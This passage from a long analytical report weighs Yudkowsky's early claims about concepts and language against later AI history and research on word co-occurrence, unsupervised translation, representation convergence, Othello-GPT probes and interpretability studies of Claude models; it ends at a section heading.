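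He went further in other posts from that year. He listed several proposals for creating AI, including running the most advanced neural network algorithms on very powerful computers, filling a computer with an enormous quantity of knowledge, and waiting for intelligence to emerge from the internet. He wrote that all the proposals let people believe they could build an AI without understanding how intelligence works. He did not believe that understanding was strictly necessary, because he thought two methods on the list would work: copying a human brain and evolving an AI by natural selection. But he was extremely sceptical about the others. He wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it, and that you need a concept of aerodynamic lift.

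A critic answered with the Montgolfier brothers, who built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke lifted it. They had seen that fabric floats over a fire, and they could build something, test it and try again. Another commenter questioned Yudkowsky's favourite example, the Wright brothers. Yudkowsky had said that their calculations took no account of birds. The commenter said that the brothers copied their central innovation, steering by warping the wings, from birds, and that they relied much more on experiments than on theory.

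The Montgolfier example fits the history of language models fairly well. Developers knew that larger networks trained on more text made better predictions, and they built them without a theory of how the networks would represent what they learned. If the 2008 posts meant that nobody could get far without such a theory, they were wrong.

Yudkowsky's defenders have offered several narrower readings. One is that he was criticising people who wanted to run a fixed algorithm on a bigger network, whereas training lets a network acquire algorithms that nobody wrote. Another is that a modern AI is built mostly by an automatic training procedure, not by a person. The procedure has no understanding of intelligence and needs a huge amount of data and computing power, which would support the claim that building without understanding is hard. These two readings deserve some weight, although neither would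 have led a reader in 2008 to expect GPT-4. A third is that he may privately have expected neural networks to succeed and kept quiet because he thought they would be dangerous. This reading deserves no weight, because we can't credit him with a forecast he never made public.

There is better evidence that Yudkowsky left the possibility open. When forecasters proposed dates for general AI around 2050, he replied that three decades was long enough for researchers to find something better than the neural networks of the time. But he also wrote that if the world ended in 2025, the technology responsible might be very similar to what already existed. LOGI had also allowed some role for neural networks in its discussion of how a mind might learn "red".

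One critic argued that the whole early community around MIRI shared an assumption against neural networks, and that some members still took their ideas about AI from Yudkowsky's old essays when they should have been reading current research. He said he changed his own mind some time between 2010 and 2014, when he realised that a few simple tricks made the standard training method far more powerful than people had assumed. He rejected the defence that Yudkowsky had merely considered other approaches safer, because their safety wouldn't matter if they never had a chance of working.

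The most forceful defence came in a reply to Garfinkel from a reader who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003. The reader wrote that Yudkowsky had never said deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) couldn't work, and had consistently said it would be extremely dangerous when it did. The reader also argued that modern AI looks much as Yudkowsky had said it would, with a few dozen lines of code defining a simple, general architecture that takes over whole fields of research, and small differences in code producing large differences in ability.

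If that is a fair account of Yudkowsky's later views, he gets credit for predicting that a simple, general architecture would succeed. But the same prediction makes LOGI's advice look worse, because LOGI had told engineers to design many specialised parts.

### A design that nobody built on

Garfinkel is less interested in neural networks than in whether Yudkowsky's plans produced results. He notes that in 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to become more than human between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. The Singularity Institute announced Flare, a new programming language for the project, and claimed in its documentation that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel sees LOGI as part of the same record of overconfidence. By 2005 Yudkowsky believed that LOGI's successor would help the project manage with fewer people, provided they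 were brilliant.

In the discussion that followed, Garfinkel said he thought LOGI was probably wrong because, as far as he had seen, nobody had built anything significant on it in a decade and a half, and there was no sign that it had started a promising but slower route to general AI.

He acknowledged that he had deliberately chosen unfavourable examples and had not properly read LOGI, and he put the chance that he would later want to correct something in the post at around 50%. In later reflections on the discussion, he wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

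LOGI's lack of successors doesn't show that it was wrong about concepts, because a theory of the mind can be correct and still be useless to engineers. Nobody built the design, so it was never tested. Flare is even weaker evidence against LOGI. The long-time reader, who had found the idea ludicrous from the start, believed that almost no work ever went into it. But LOGI was also meant to guide people building an AI, and it has done badly at that. Several large industrial laboratories have now built systems with some of the abilities it aimed for, using a method it never discussed.

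Garfinkel's more telling example is a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team making a few deep discoveries and then building a self-reprogramming AI in a basement. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", roughly the knowledge a system has taken in. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzee brains have mostly the same architecture as ours, yet there is no branch of science in which chimpanzees do better than humans by having more relevant content. He thought a small improvement in architecture had made the difference between the two species.

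The comparison with chimpanzees shows that content is not enough when the learner can't use it, but it doesn't show how much content a capable learner needs. Language models have needed an enormous amount, so Hanson came closer to being right on this question. Garfinkel conceded that Hanson was wrong to think well of Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and too confident that AI would need many different modules. LOGI was right to condemn hand-entered knowledge, but it also embraced the idea of many modules, and was probably wrong about how many its builders would have to design.

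### MIRI's reply that the method never mattered

The argument resumed in 2025, after Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence. Clara Collier, reviewing it for the magazine *Asterisk*, wrote that Yudkowsky had been highly sceptical of neural networks for years, and credited him for admitting that this was a mistake. She complained that his and Soares's conclusions had stayed the same since 2008 even though AI systems had changed completely.

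A commenter on MIRI's appeal for donations said that Yudkowsky had once considered symbolic AI, in which programmers write a system's knowledge and rules by hand, more promising than deep learning, and had never explained why he changed his mind. The commenter relied partly on his memory of remarks Yudkowsky had made on Facebook. In January 2026 he found those remarks, reported that he had misremembered important details, and told readers to treat his recollections as unreliable.

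The charge is doubtful even without that correction. Another participant pointed out that in 2008 Yudkowsky said traditional symbolic AI systems would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". LOGI had criticised hand-written symbols just as strongly. Many methods exist besides hand-written symbols and today's neural networks, so critics will misdescribe the early designs if they assume that anyone sceptical of one must have believed in the other.

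A MIRI employee also replied, but warned that he could not speak for Yudkowsky with authority. As he understood it, Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would create general AI. Some of Yudkowsky's guesses about methods were wrong, he said, but this did not matter to the larger argument. He compared the situation to playing chess against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can reliably predict its moves.

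The reply effectively gives up the early designs, whether or not the case for AI risk really is independent of the method. LOGI gave firm instructions about what to build first, so Yudkowsky's agnosticism about methods probably came later.

The reply also invites a complaint nearly opposite to Garfinkel's. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence and is not. Their title suggests that no observation could count against the book's argument, while Garfinkel thinks observations have already counted against Yudkowsky. Both could be right, because the early designs and forecasts were specific enough to fail, and MIRI's current argument relies on them much less.

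### Which of the five claims the concessions reach

Most of these statements concern the last two of the concept-before-language view's five claims. Claim 4 is that engineers must build the senses and concepts before language, and claim 5 is that fluent language will therefore arrive late.

| Concession or charge | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in *My Naturalistic Awakening*: LOGI stayed too close to the human mind | Claim 4, by removing a reason to believe it |
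| Yudkowsky to Fridman: transformers went further than he expected | Claim 4, indirectly |
| MIRI colleague: language ability came before general scientific ability | Claim 5 |
| The "understanding English" exchange | Claim 5, weakly |
| Garfinkel: nobody built on LOGI | None directly, but it counts against LOGI as a plan |
| Pope and others: the early work dismissed neural networks | Claim 4, if they read it correctly |
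| Collier and the 2025–26 commenter: the conclusions survived a change of technology | None |

Events have gone against claim 5 more than against the other claims. Its defenders can still say that LOGI never stated it as a firm forecast. The MIRI colleague admitted that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee language ability coming so early, but this doesn't show that they had held the claim.

The concession to Fridman bears on claim 4 only when combined with the fact that nobody designed senses or a store of concepts for transformers before training them on text. Given that fact, each advance transformers make counts against the idea that engineers must build those layers first. Yudkowsky conceded the advance but did not draw that conclusion. He could also retreat to the weaker claim that a mind must have the lower layers, however it acquires them. Nothing he or MIRI conceded bears on that version.

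None of the concessions mentions claim 2, that any mind needs sensory experience to form concepts, or claim 3, that text alone doesn't carry enough to recover meaning. Someone could accept every concession and still believe that GPT-4 produces fluent sentences without concepts behind them. They would say the mistake was to suppose that fluency required concepts, and they could keep the same account of where concepts come from.

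The surprise about timing does raise some doubt about claim 3. If fluent language came early because text contains more information about the world than Yudkowsky had supposed, then his argument about "G0025" and the hamburger doesn't extend to ordinary writing. If it came early because fluency needs less understanding than anyone had supposed, the argument is unaffected. The MIRI colleague said the surprise had changed "some of our models of AI", but did not say which explanation he accepted.

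## Can meaning be recovered from text if every word is an arbitrary label?

LOGI's argument about G0025, the renamed token that could have meant hamburger or chair, is its easiest claim about words to test. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's comparison to learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese.

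A language model starts its training in that position, because its tokens are arbitrary numbers. If the renaming argument applies to ordinary text, a model can never understand more than someone who has only the Chinese dictionary. Whether it applies depends on how much pattern there is among words, which researchers can measure.

### Counting the company that words keep

In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea called the distributional hypothesis. Another linguist, J. R. Firth, wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". A program can use this idea to infer that "hamburger" and "sandwich" are similar because both appear near "eat" and "lunch", even if it has no information that either is food.

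Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of text windows (short stretches of perhaps ten words) that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A PMI of 0 means that the two words appear together exactly as often as they would by chance. Each additional point doubles how often they appear together relative to chance.

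Suppose a text has 1,000 windows, and "hamburger", "chair", "eat" and "sit" each occur in 100 of them. Each word has a probability of 0.1, so two unrelated words should share 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the windows, or 10. If "hamburger" and "eat" share 40, four times the chance level, their PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. If "hamburger" and "sit" share 5, half the chance level, their PMI is log₂ 0.5 = −1. "Chair" has the opposite pattern, with a high PMI with "sit" and a low one with "eat".

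| | eat (G0107) | sit (G0112) |
|---|---|---|
| **hamburger (G0025)** | 40 windows, PMI 2 | 5 windows, PMI −1 |
| **chair (G0031)** | 5 windows, PMI −1 | 40 windows, PMI 2 |

Replacing the words with their codes changes none of these numbers, because the calculation never used the words' spelling. But someone who sees only the codes can't tell which words they stand for. Even if they know that G0025 and G0031 are the nouns, two readings fit equally well. G0025 could be "hamburger" and G0107 "eat", or G0025 could be "chair" and G0107 "sit". Yudkowsky's claim holds for a table this small and symmetrical.

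We can now add the word "hot", which shares 20 windows with "hamburger", 2 with "chair" and none with either verb. However common "hot" is overall, its PMI with "hamburger" is log₂ 10 (about 3.3) higher than its PMI with "chair". Swapping the two nouns with each other and the two verbs with each other now changes the table, because "hot" would then occur mostly with "chair". We also no longer need to know which codes are nouns, since "hot" occurs only with nouns. Only one assignment of the five words to the five codes now fits the counts.

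But to choose that assignment, a reader has to know that people write about hot hamburgers more than about hot chairs. The extra word makes the codes decipherable to someone who already knows this.

Real text has tens of thousands of words and far more opportunities to break a symmetry. Some near-symmetries probably remain, such as those between "left" and "right" or "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". Researchers first used pairs of languages to test whether the rest of the vocabulary is distinctive enough to decipher.

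### Matching two languages without a dictionary

Seven years before LOGI, Rapp suggested in *Identifying Word Translations in Non-Parallel Texts* (1995) that a program could find translations by comparing unrelated texts in two languages. He assumed that if two words often occur together in one language, their translations will often occur together in the other.

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) made this work for large vocabularies in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*. They represented each word as a vector, a list of 300 numbers that training adjusts until words with similar contexts have similar lists. A popular way of producing such vectors amounts to compressing a table of PMI values. The researchers used vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. They then looked for something close to a rotation that would align one language's vectors with the other's, without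 using any known translations.

The method first trains two programs against each other. One is trained to distinguish rotated Spanish vectors from English ones, while the other adjusts the rotation to make this harder. Once the two sets of vectors roughly overlap, the method finds pairs of frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours and uses them as a provisional dictionary. It then calculates the rotation that best fits this dictionary. A final correction accounts for "hubs", words whose vectors are close to those of many others.

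The researchers tested 1,500 words for each pair of languages, with 200,000 possible translations for every word. From Spanish to English, the method's top-ranked translation was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a similar method that started from a real dictionary of 5,000 words. Both methods did worse on more distant languages. From English to Russian, the method without a dictionary was right 44.0% of the time and the one with a dictionary 51.7%. From English to Chinese, the figures were 32.5% and 42.7%.

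The method's accuracy depended heavily on the texts. It translated words from English to Italian with 66.2% accuracy using vectors from Wikipedia, but only 45.1% using vectors from a different collection. The researchers suspected that Wikipedia's language editions have unusually similar patterns of word co-occurrence, perhaps because they cover similar subjects in similar ways. The method also made some elementary mistakes, such as translating the Esperanto word for "I" as "sorry".

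A year later, in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018) translated whole sentences with a system trained on separate collections of text in each language and no translated sentences. On a standard English–French test, the system scored 28.1 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. That was more than 11 points above earlier systems of this kind.

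If someone replaced every English word with a random code, the word-matching method should still work nearly as well, since it never compares spellings across languages. A Spanish speaker could look up G0025, find *hamburguesa*, and deduce what the code meant because they already know what *hamburguesa* means. A computer that matched Chinese with Finnish would link two sets of labels but might understand neither language.

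### Matching words with pictures

Matching words with something other than words would be more impressive. In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) asked whether this is possible in principle. They had in mind the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's puzzle about a speaker who says "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears or the colour of its fur. Quine suggested that its meaning may come from its place in a system of concepts, and Roads and Love tested how much of the meaning can be inferred from that place.

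Their text system was a set of word vectors derived from 840 billion tokens of web pages. For the image system, they counted which kinds of things appeared together in about nine million labeled photographs. The two systems shared 434 concepts.

Roads and Love scored each mapping between the text and image concepts by how well it preserved similarity. If "fox" and "rabbit" are close together in the text system, the image concepts matched to them should be close together too. The score is the correlation between the two systems' similarities over all pairs of concepts. There are 434! possible one-to-one mappings (434 × 433 × 432 and so on), a number with more than 900 digits, and only one is correct. Roads and Love sampled up to 10,000 mappings at each level of accuracy. More accurate mappings almost always scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between accuracy and score.

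The correlation between accuracy and score rose with the number of concepts, from 0.16 with 10 concepts to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Roads and Love add that with just two concepts, neither would have a distinctive signature. So the learning problem gets easier as the vocabulary grows, whereas someone who has to be taught every word separately needs more lessons.

Some mistakes also lowered the score more than others. Exchanging two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered it by 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts from different groups, such as a fruit and a musical instrument. If the same pattern holds for food and furniture, a program is much more likely to mistake a hamburger for a sandwich than for a chair.

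Roads and Love, however, already knew the correct pairing and showed that it would score higher than most others. They did not search for it among the many possible pairings, which is a separate problem, and in small sets of concepts some wrong pairings scored higher than the right one. Human categories had also shaped the image system, because people and programs had labelled the photographs. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a network that had learned from unlabelled pixels, they still found fairly strong alignment, but they used one photograph for each of a set of categories that people had chosen.

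*Aligning to learn*, the abstract of a 2024 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that children also appear to align systems such as text and images when they learn labels for objects. If so, learning words would be less like tagging concepts one at a time, but it wouldn't mean that the words came before the concepts.

### Reading an unknown model's codes

Neural networks that convert text into vectors provide another test. Companies use them to search documents, storing one vector for each passage. Each model encodes text in its own way, and when two models are built on different base networks, directly comparing their vectors for the same passage works no better than guessing.

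Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a program that learns to translate between these codes. It trains on a million vectors from each model, all from different passages, so it has no matched pairs to learn from. Like the word-translation method, it uses a contest between programs to make the two sets indistinguishable. It must also recover the original vector after translating it to the other code and back, and preserve how similar the vectors are to one another.

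The researchers then gave the program new vectors and checked whether each translation was closer to the right vector than to any of the other 8,191 in a batch. On text like its training data, it succeeded 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. For models with different base networks, comparing the vectors without translating them succeeded about 0% of the time. Some models with the same base network were so alike that their vectors hardly needed translation, so their near-perfect results are weak evidence that the program can translate.

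Medical records were much harder. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% between models with different base networks, and from almost 0% to 72% when one of the models was CLIP, which learned from images as well as text. Accuracy also depended on the amount of data. For one pair of models, it fell to 1% when the program had only 10,000 vectors from one of them, but it was already 81% with 50,000.

These experiments come close to reversing the renaming of a semantic network. The researchers took vectors from a model they treated as unknown, translated them into the code of a model they could use, and recovered information about the original documents. For some pairs of models, another AI system judged that the reconstructed text revealed information about up to 80% of the company emails in a sample. The researchers needed to know that the hidden documents were in English and to have a second model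 whose code they could already turn back into text.

### Are models converging on the same picture of the world?

Results like these suggest that different networks learn similar things. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as models become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this comparison, text and images are both shadows, and a good enough learner recovers the world that cast them.

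They support the idea with a mathematical argument about an idealised world made up of separate events. A camera records each event as a picture, and a writer records it as a sentence. If every event always produces the same picture and the same sentence, and no two events share either, then two pictures occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences. PMI is therefore the same for both. The researchers show that a learner trained to tell observations that occurred close together from observations picked at random can end up with vectors f such that

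f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

where c is a constant. The product on the left measures how similar the model's representations of a and b are. One learner could see only pictures and another only text, and both would arrive at the same similarities.

Real sentences do not match the things they describe one-to-one. A sentence about a cat usually leaves out its colour, so many different cats fit it. Huh and colleagues ask how language could convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey a belief in free speech. They suggest that two models' representations can match only as far as their data contain the same information. Consistent with this, more detailed captions brought language models' representations closer to vision models' representations of the same images.

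Colour is a good test case because Yudkowsky thought we know that red excludes green because we have seen both. When Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, they got roughly the layout of a standard map of human colour perception. Representations learned from text produced roughly the same layout. So text contains a good deal of information about which colours resemble each other, even though nobody wrote it to record this.

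The evidence for convergence in general is more mixed. Huh and colleagues took captioned images from Wikipedia and found each image's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The two sets of neighbours matched more closely for better language models, but the agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers left open whether that is strong or weak.

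In their critique, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours for each item. They show that unrelated representations would score 10/1,023 on average, or about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is well above that, but it means the two models share fewer than two neighbours out of ten.

Gröger and colleagues' main point is that some other measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks produce longer vectors, which match better by accident when the sample is small. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks, which have more layers, get more chances to match well by accident. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, measured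 the similarity that remained, and counted only similarity above that level.

After this correction, most of the evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared. The correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. As models become more capable, they increasingly place the same things close together, but the distances between things do not become more alike. This probably makes words harder to match with images than with words in another language, because the method for matching languages relies on a rotation, which keeps every distance the same.

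Other critics doubt that the hypothesis is clear enough to test. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers don't agree on what the representations are supposed to converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that systems learn similar structures from different kinds of data, but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations can't converge to the pattern of events in the world, because that pattern isn't itself a representation. A supporter could reply that representations converge to an accurate model of the pattern, but would then have to explain what makes it a model of the world and not of something else with the same pattern.

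### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised that problem in 1928 in response to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the physical world's structure, the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things themselves are like. Newman replied that if we are free to choose the relations, we can find any structure in any collection that has enough members. So if structure is all we know about the world, we know little more than how many things it contains.

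The same is true of the table with "hot" in it. We can assign one of five coins to each code and say that two coins are related by the number 40 whenever their codes share 40 windows. The coins then have exactly the same structure as the table. With "hot" added, the table matches the five English words in only one way, but it also matches the coins in only one way. We can therefore use a distinctive pattern to match two systems once we have both, but not to determine which second system is the right one.

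This is why every experiment above began with two systems, and why somebody had to understand one of them before matching them could reveal what anything meant. LOGI's dictionary comparison reflects the same distinction, because it is about learning Chinese as a first language. Someone who already speaks English can match the Chinese with English, and the translation experiments suggest that with enough Chinese text, they could work out much of its meaning.

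One reply to Newman is that we are not free to choose the relations. People write "hot" near "hamburger" because they have cooked and eaten hot hamburgers, and nothing like that connects their writing with five coins. This is a good reason to say the text is about hamburgers, but it relies on the text's history as well as its pattern. A model that receives only the text has no independent access to that history.

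Another reply is that the objection applies equally to the senses. A brain receives nerve signals, whose pattern also fits many things besides the world that caused them. If pattern alone can't give a text-only model meaning, it can't give a sighted person meaning either. A defender of the senses therefore has to say what the senses provide besides pattern, such as a causal link to particular objects or the ability to act on them. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller demand something similar of language models in a thought experiment about an eavesdropping octopus.

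*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related criticism of the convergence research. Showing that two sets of representations vary together doesn't settle what either represents. A pattern that becomes active for hamburgers might represent hamburgers, or anything that is either a hamburger or a convincing plastic copy. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations to carry out tasks. This is close to LOGI's stronger grades of binding, which also depend on what a system can do with its model.

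### Hand-built networks and large collections of text

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against the small networks that researchers typed in by hand. Suppose a network records that a hamburger is a kind of food and a chair is a kind of furniture. If someone renames everything, including the links, the two facts have the same structure, and nothing distinguishes the hamburger from the chair. Hand-built networks also usually record only whether a link exists, whereas text shows how often words occur together. The result of 0.16 for ten concepts suggests that little can be recovered from a small system, even one with graded similarities.

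But he said the meanings could not be recovered, and he put no limit on the size of the network. A network with hundreds of thousands of uneven links might be distinctive enough to match with another system, although none of these experiments tried this. LOGI's Martian could recognise a table of sums only because it already knew arithmetic, so by LOGI's own standard, a person deciphering a system may use some prior knowledge.

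By that standard, the renaming argument fails for large collections of text. Researchers have matched thousands of words across languages without a dictionary, and there is good evidence that word patterns also carry information about which things look alike or appear together. Yudkowsky's general reason for thinking the meanings were lost was that leaving out the senses "leaves no raw material to work with". A large body of writing contains plenty of raw material, because the people who wrote it had senses and their experience affected which words they put together.

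That undermines the main argument for claim 3, that text alone doesn't carry enough to recover meaning, but it doesn't refute the claim for a learner that has only text. Such a learner has no second language or pictures to match its words with. It has direct access to a few of the things people write about, since text contains commas, sentences and lists in alphabetical order. A text-only model can therefore compare what people write about commas with actual commas, but it can't do this for most things, such as hamburgers.

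## Do language models form concepts, or only associations between words?

A table that counts how often "hamburger" appears near "eat" records an association between two words. A model trained on text could be an enormous, compressed version of such a table, or training could have turned the associations into something that works like a concept. LOGI helps distinguish these possibilities by listing what a concept has to do. A mind must be able to use a concept to recognise instances and to alter a mental image, combine it with other concepts, and learn it from experience with a feasible amount of computation.

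The experiments below were not designed to test LOGI, so matching their results to its requirements is this report's interpretation. A text-only model also has no mental images to alter. The closest substitute is its internal representation of the situation the text describes, and anyone who insists on LOGI's strict sense of a concept will reject that substitute.

### Finding a board in a list of moves

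Games are useful for testing this because researchers know exactly what the text describes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The network received only the squares that the players chose, in order, as 60 arbitrary tokens, without the rules or a picture of the board. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so the move that placed it doesn't reveal its current colour.

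The researchers trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not memorised whole games, they trained a second copy without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The second network's error rate was 0.02%.

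They then used probes to look for the board state inside the network. A probe is a program trained to read some fact, such as the colour of the disc on square E6, from a network's internal activity. A linear probe can only multiply each number in that activity by a fixed weight and add up the results. A nonlinear probe can also combine the numbers in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest error rate for each kind of probe at any layer. Always guessing "empty" would give an error rate of about 47%.

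| | Untrained network | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear probe** | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| **Nonlinear probe** | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe is itself a small network, so it might have learned to compute the board from past moves. But the same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, which suggests that Othello-GPT did most of that computation.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* why the linear probes had failed. Li and colleagues had trained them to tell black discs from white ones, but the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe can read that easily. Li and colleagues had not thought to look for this distinction, which suits a network that has to predict moves for both players.

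Other networks also learn the Othello board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' representations to the board without labelled examples.

### Changing the board

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network might never use it. Li and colleagues therefore tried to change the network's record of the board while it was running. They chose one disc, say a white one on E6, and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output was a black disc there. They repeated this at each later layer so that the network could not restore the original colour from the moves it had received. The network then tended to predict moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is much better evidence that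 the network uses its record of the board than the probe's accuracy is, because the transcript had not changed and only the internal record could explain the new predictions.

Yudkowsky used a red lemon to illustrate how guiding changes with a recogniser might fail. Here the result was coherent enough for the rest of the network to use, although a disc's colour is far simpler to impose than a lemon's.

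Researchers often use a simpler method, called steering, with language models. If h is the list of numbers that represents a token at some layer, and v is a list associated with a concept, they replace h with

h + αv

and let the network continue. A large positive α amplifies the concept, and a negative one suppresses it. If v really represents the concept, the change should affect what the model writes in ways that make sense.

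### Looking for concepts in language models

Language models are harder to study than Othello-GPT because nobody has a complete list of what they might represent. They also seem to represent many more concepts than they have numbers. A network can do this by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular mixture of all its numbers, and letting the directions overlap. This method, called superposition, works as long as only a few concepts are active at a time.

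Researchers separate the overlapping directions by training a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of directions, known as features, and rebuilds each list of numbers from only a few of them. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance, so they find out what a feature responds to by examining the text that activates it.

In 2024, Anthropic reported a feature in one of its Claude models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in several other languages and in photographs. Such a feature is hard to describe as an association between words. When the researchers greatly amplified it and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. A year later, they studied how a newer Claude model completes "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages,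 along with others specific to each.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for concepts of place and time in Llama 2, a family of text-only models. They ran the names of cities, landmarks and historical figures through the models and trained linear probes to estimate where each place was or when each person lived. The probes recovered a recognisable map of the world. But people mention Lyon with Marseille more often than with Osaka, so associations between words already contain much of the map, and the result fits Yudkowsky's account of a concept less well than it seems to. The probes also don't show whether the models use the map when they answer questions.

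Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, relied much more on interventions. Working at Anthropic, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, and h_final is the list at the last layer, from which the model chooses its next token. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ affects h_final. The researchers averaged it over many positions in a thousand prompts to pick out words the model is generally ready to use, not just the one it is about to produce. This gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary.

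One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was active in the middle of the network. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such a swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

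Someone who thinks the model has only associations could say that "spider" is strongly linked to "8", and that the swap just put some "6" into the network. To test this, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers themselves. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model represents the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

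The experiment also meets LOGI's imposition requirement better than amplifying the bridge does. The researchers used the same direction to detect "spider" and to remove it, and the rest of the computation adjusted to the new animal, so the direction resembles the single pattern in Yudkowsky's account.

Anthropic trained the Claude models on images and with reinforcement learning as well as on text, so these results show that such networks can have concepts, but not that text alone was enough to produce them. Anthropic was also testing its own models, although *J-Space*, an explainer published on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. The method covers only single-token words, so it misses many concepts that take several tokens to name.

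### Present in the network, but not in use

The 2026 experiments include a clear example of why a successful probe can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and found that the direction for "Spanish" was active whatever they asked it to do next. They then replaced that direction with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the passage's language, and it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language.

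But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still identified a French sentence in the middle of the passage as out of place. A probe would have found "Spanish" in all these cases, but only some of the tasks depended on that representation. The model must have used other information about the language to write, which the swap didn't change.

The same researchers compared the word directions they had found with a broader representation of each concept, taken from the model's activity when it was asked to talk about that concept. The part made up of word directions accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the broader representation. But when the model had to think of something and name it, swapping this small part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, while swapping everything else did so 5% of the time.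 A concept's effect on what the model reports can therefore depend on a small part of its representation, which researchers could easily miss if they looked only for the largest patterns.

### Combining one concept with another

LOGI also requires concepts to combine. Gurnee and colleagues tested a simple form of this with prompts about France's capital, language and continent. They swapped France for China in the same way for every prompt, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. If each answer depended on a separate association with the word "France", there would be no reason to expect the same change to work for all of them.

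They repeated the experiment with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The researchers suggest that the model may do arithmetic with small numbers in some other part of its representations, or that its concepts of the numbers don't match the words for them.

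These results show that the model can use one representation in several operations, but not that it can adjust one concept to fit another, as imagining a triangular light bulb requires. Naming China's capital doesn't require this, and the fact appears many times in the training text. A fair test would need combinations that never occur in that text, which are hard to find when it includes much of the internet. Even Yudkowsky's light bulb wouldn't work, since his description of it has been online for years.

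### The map with impossible streets

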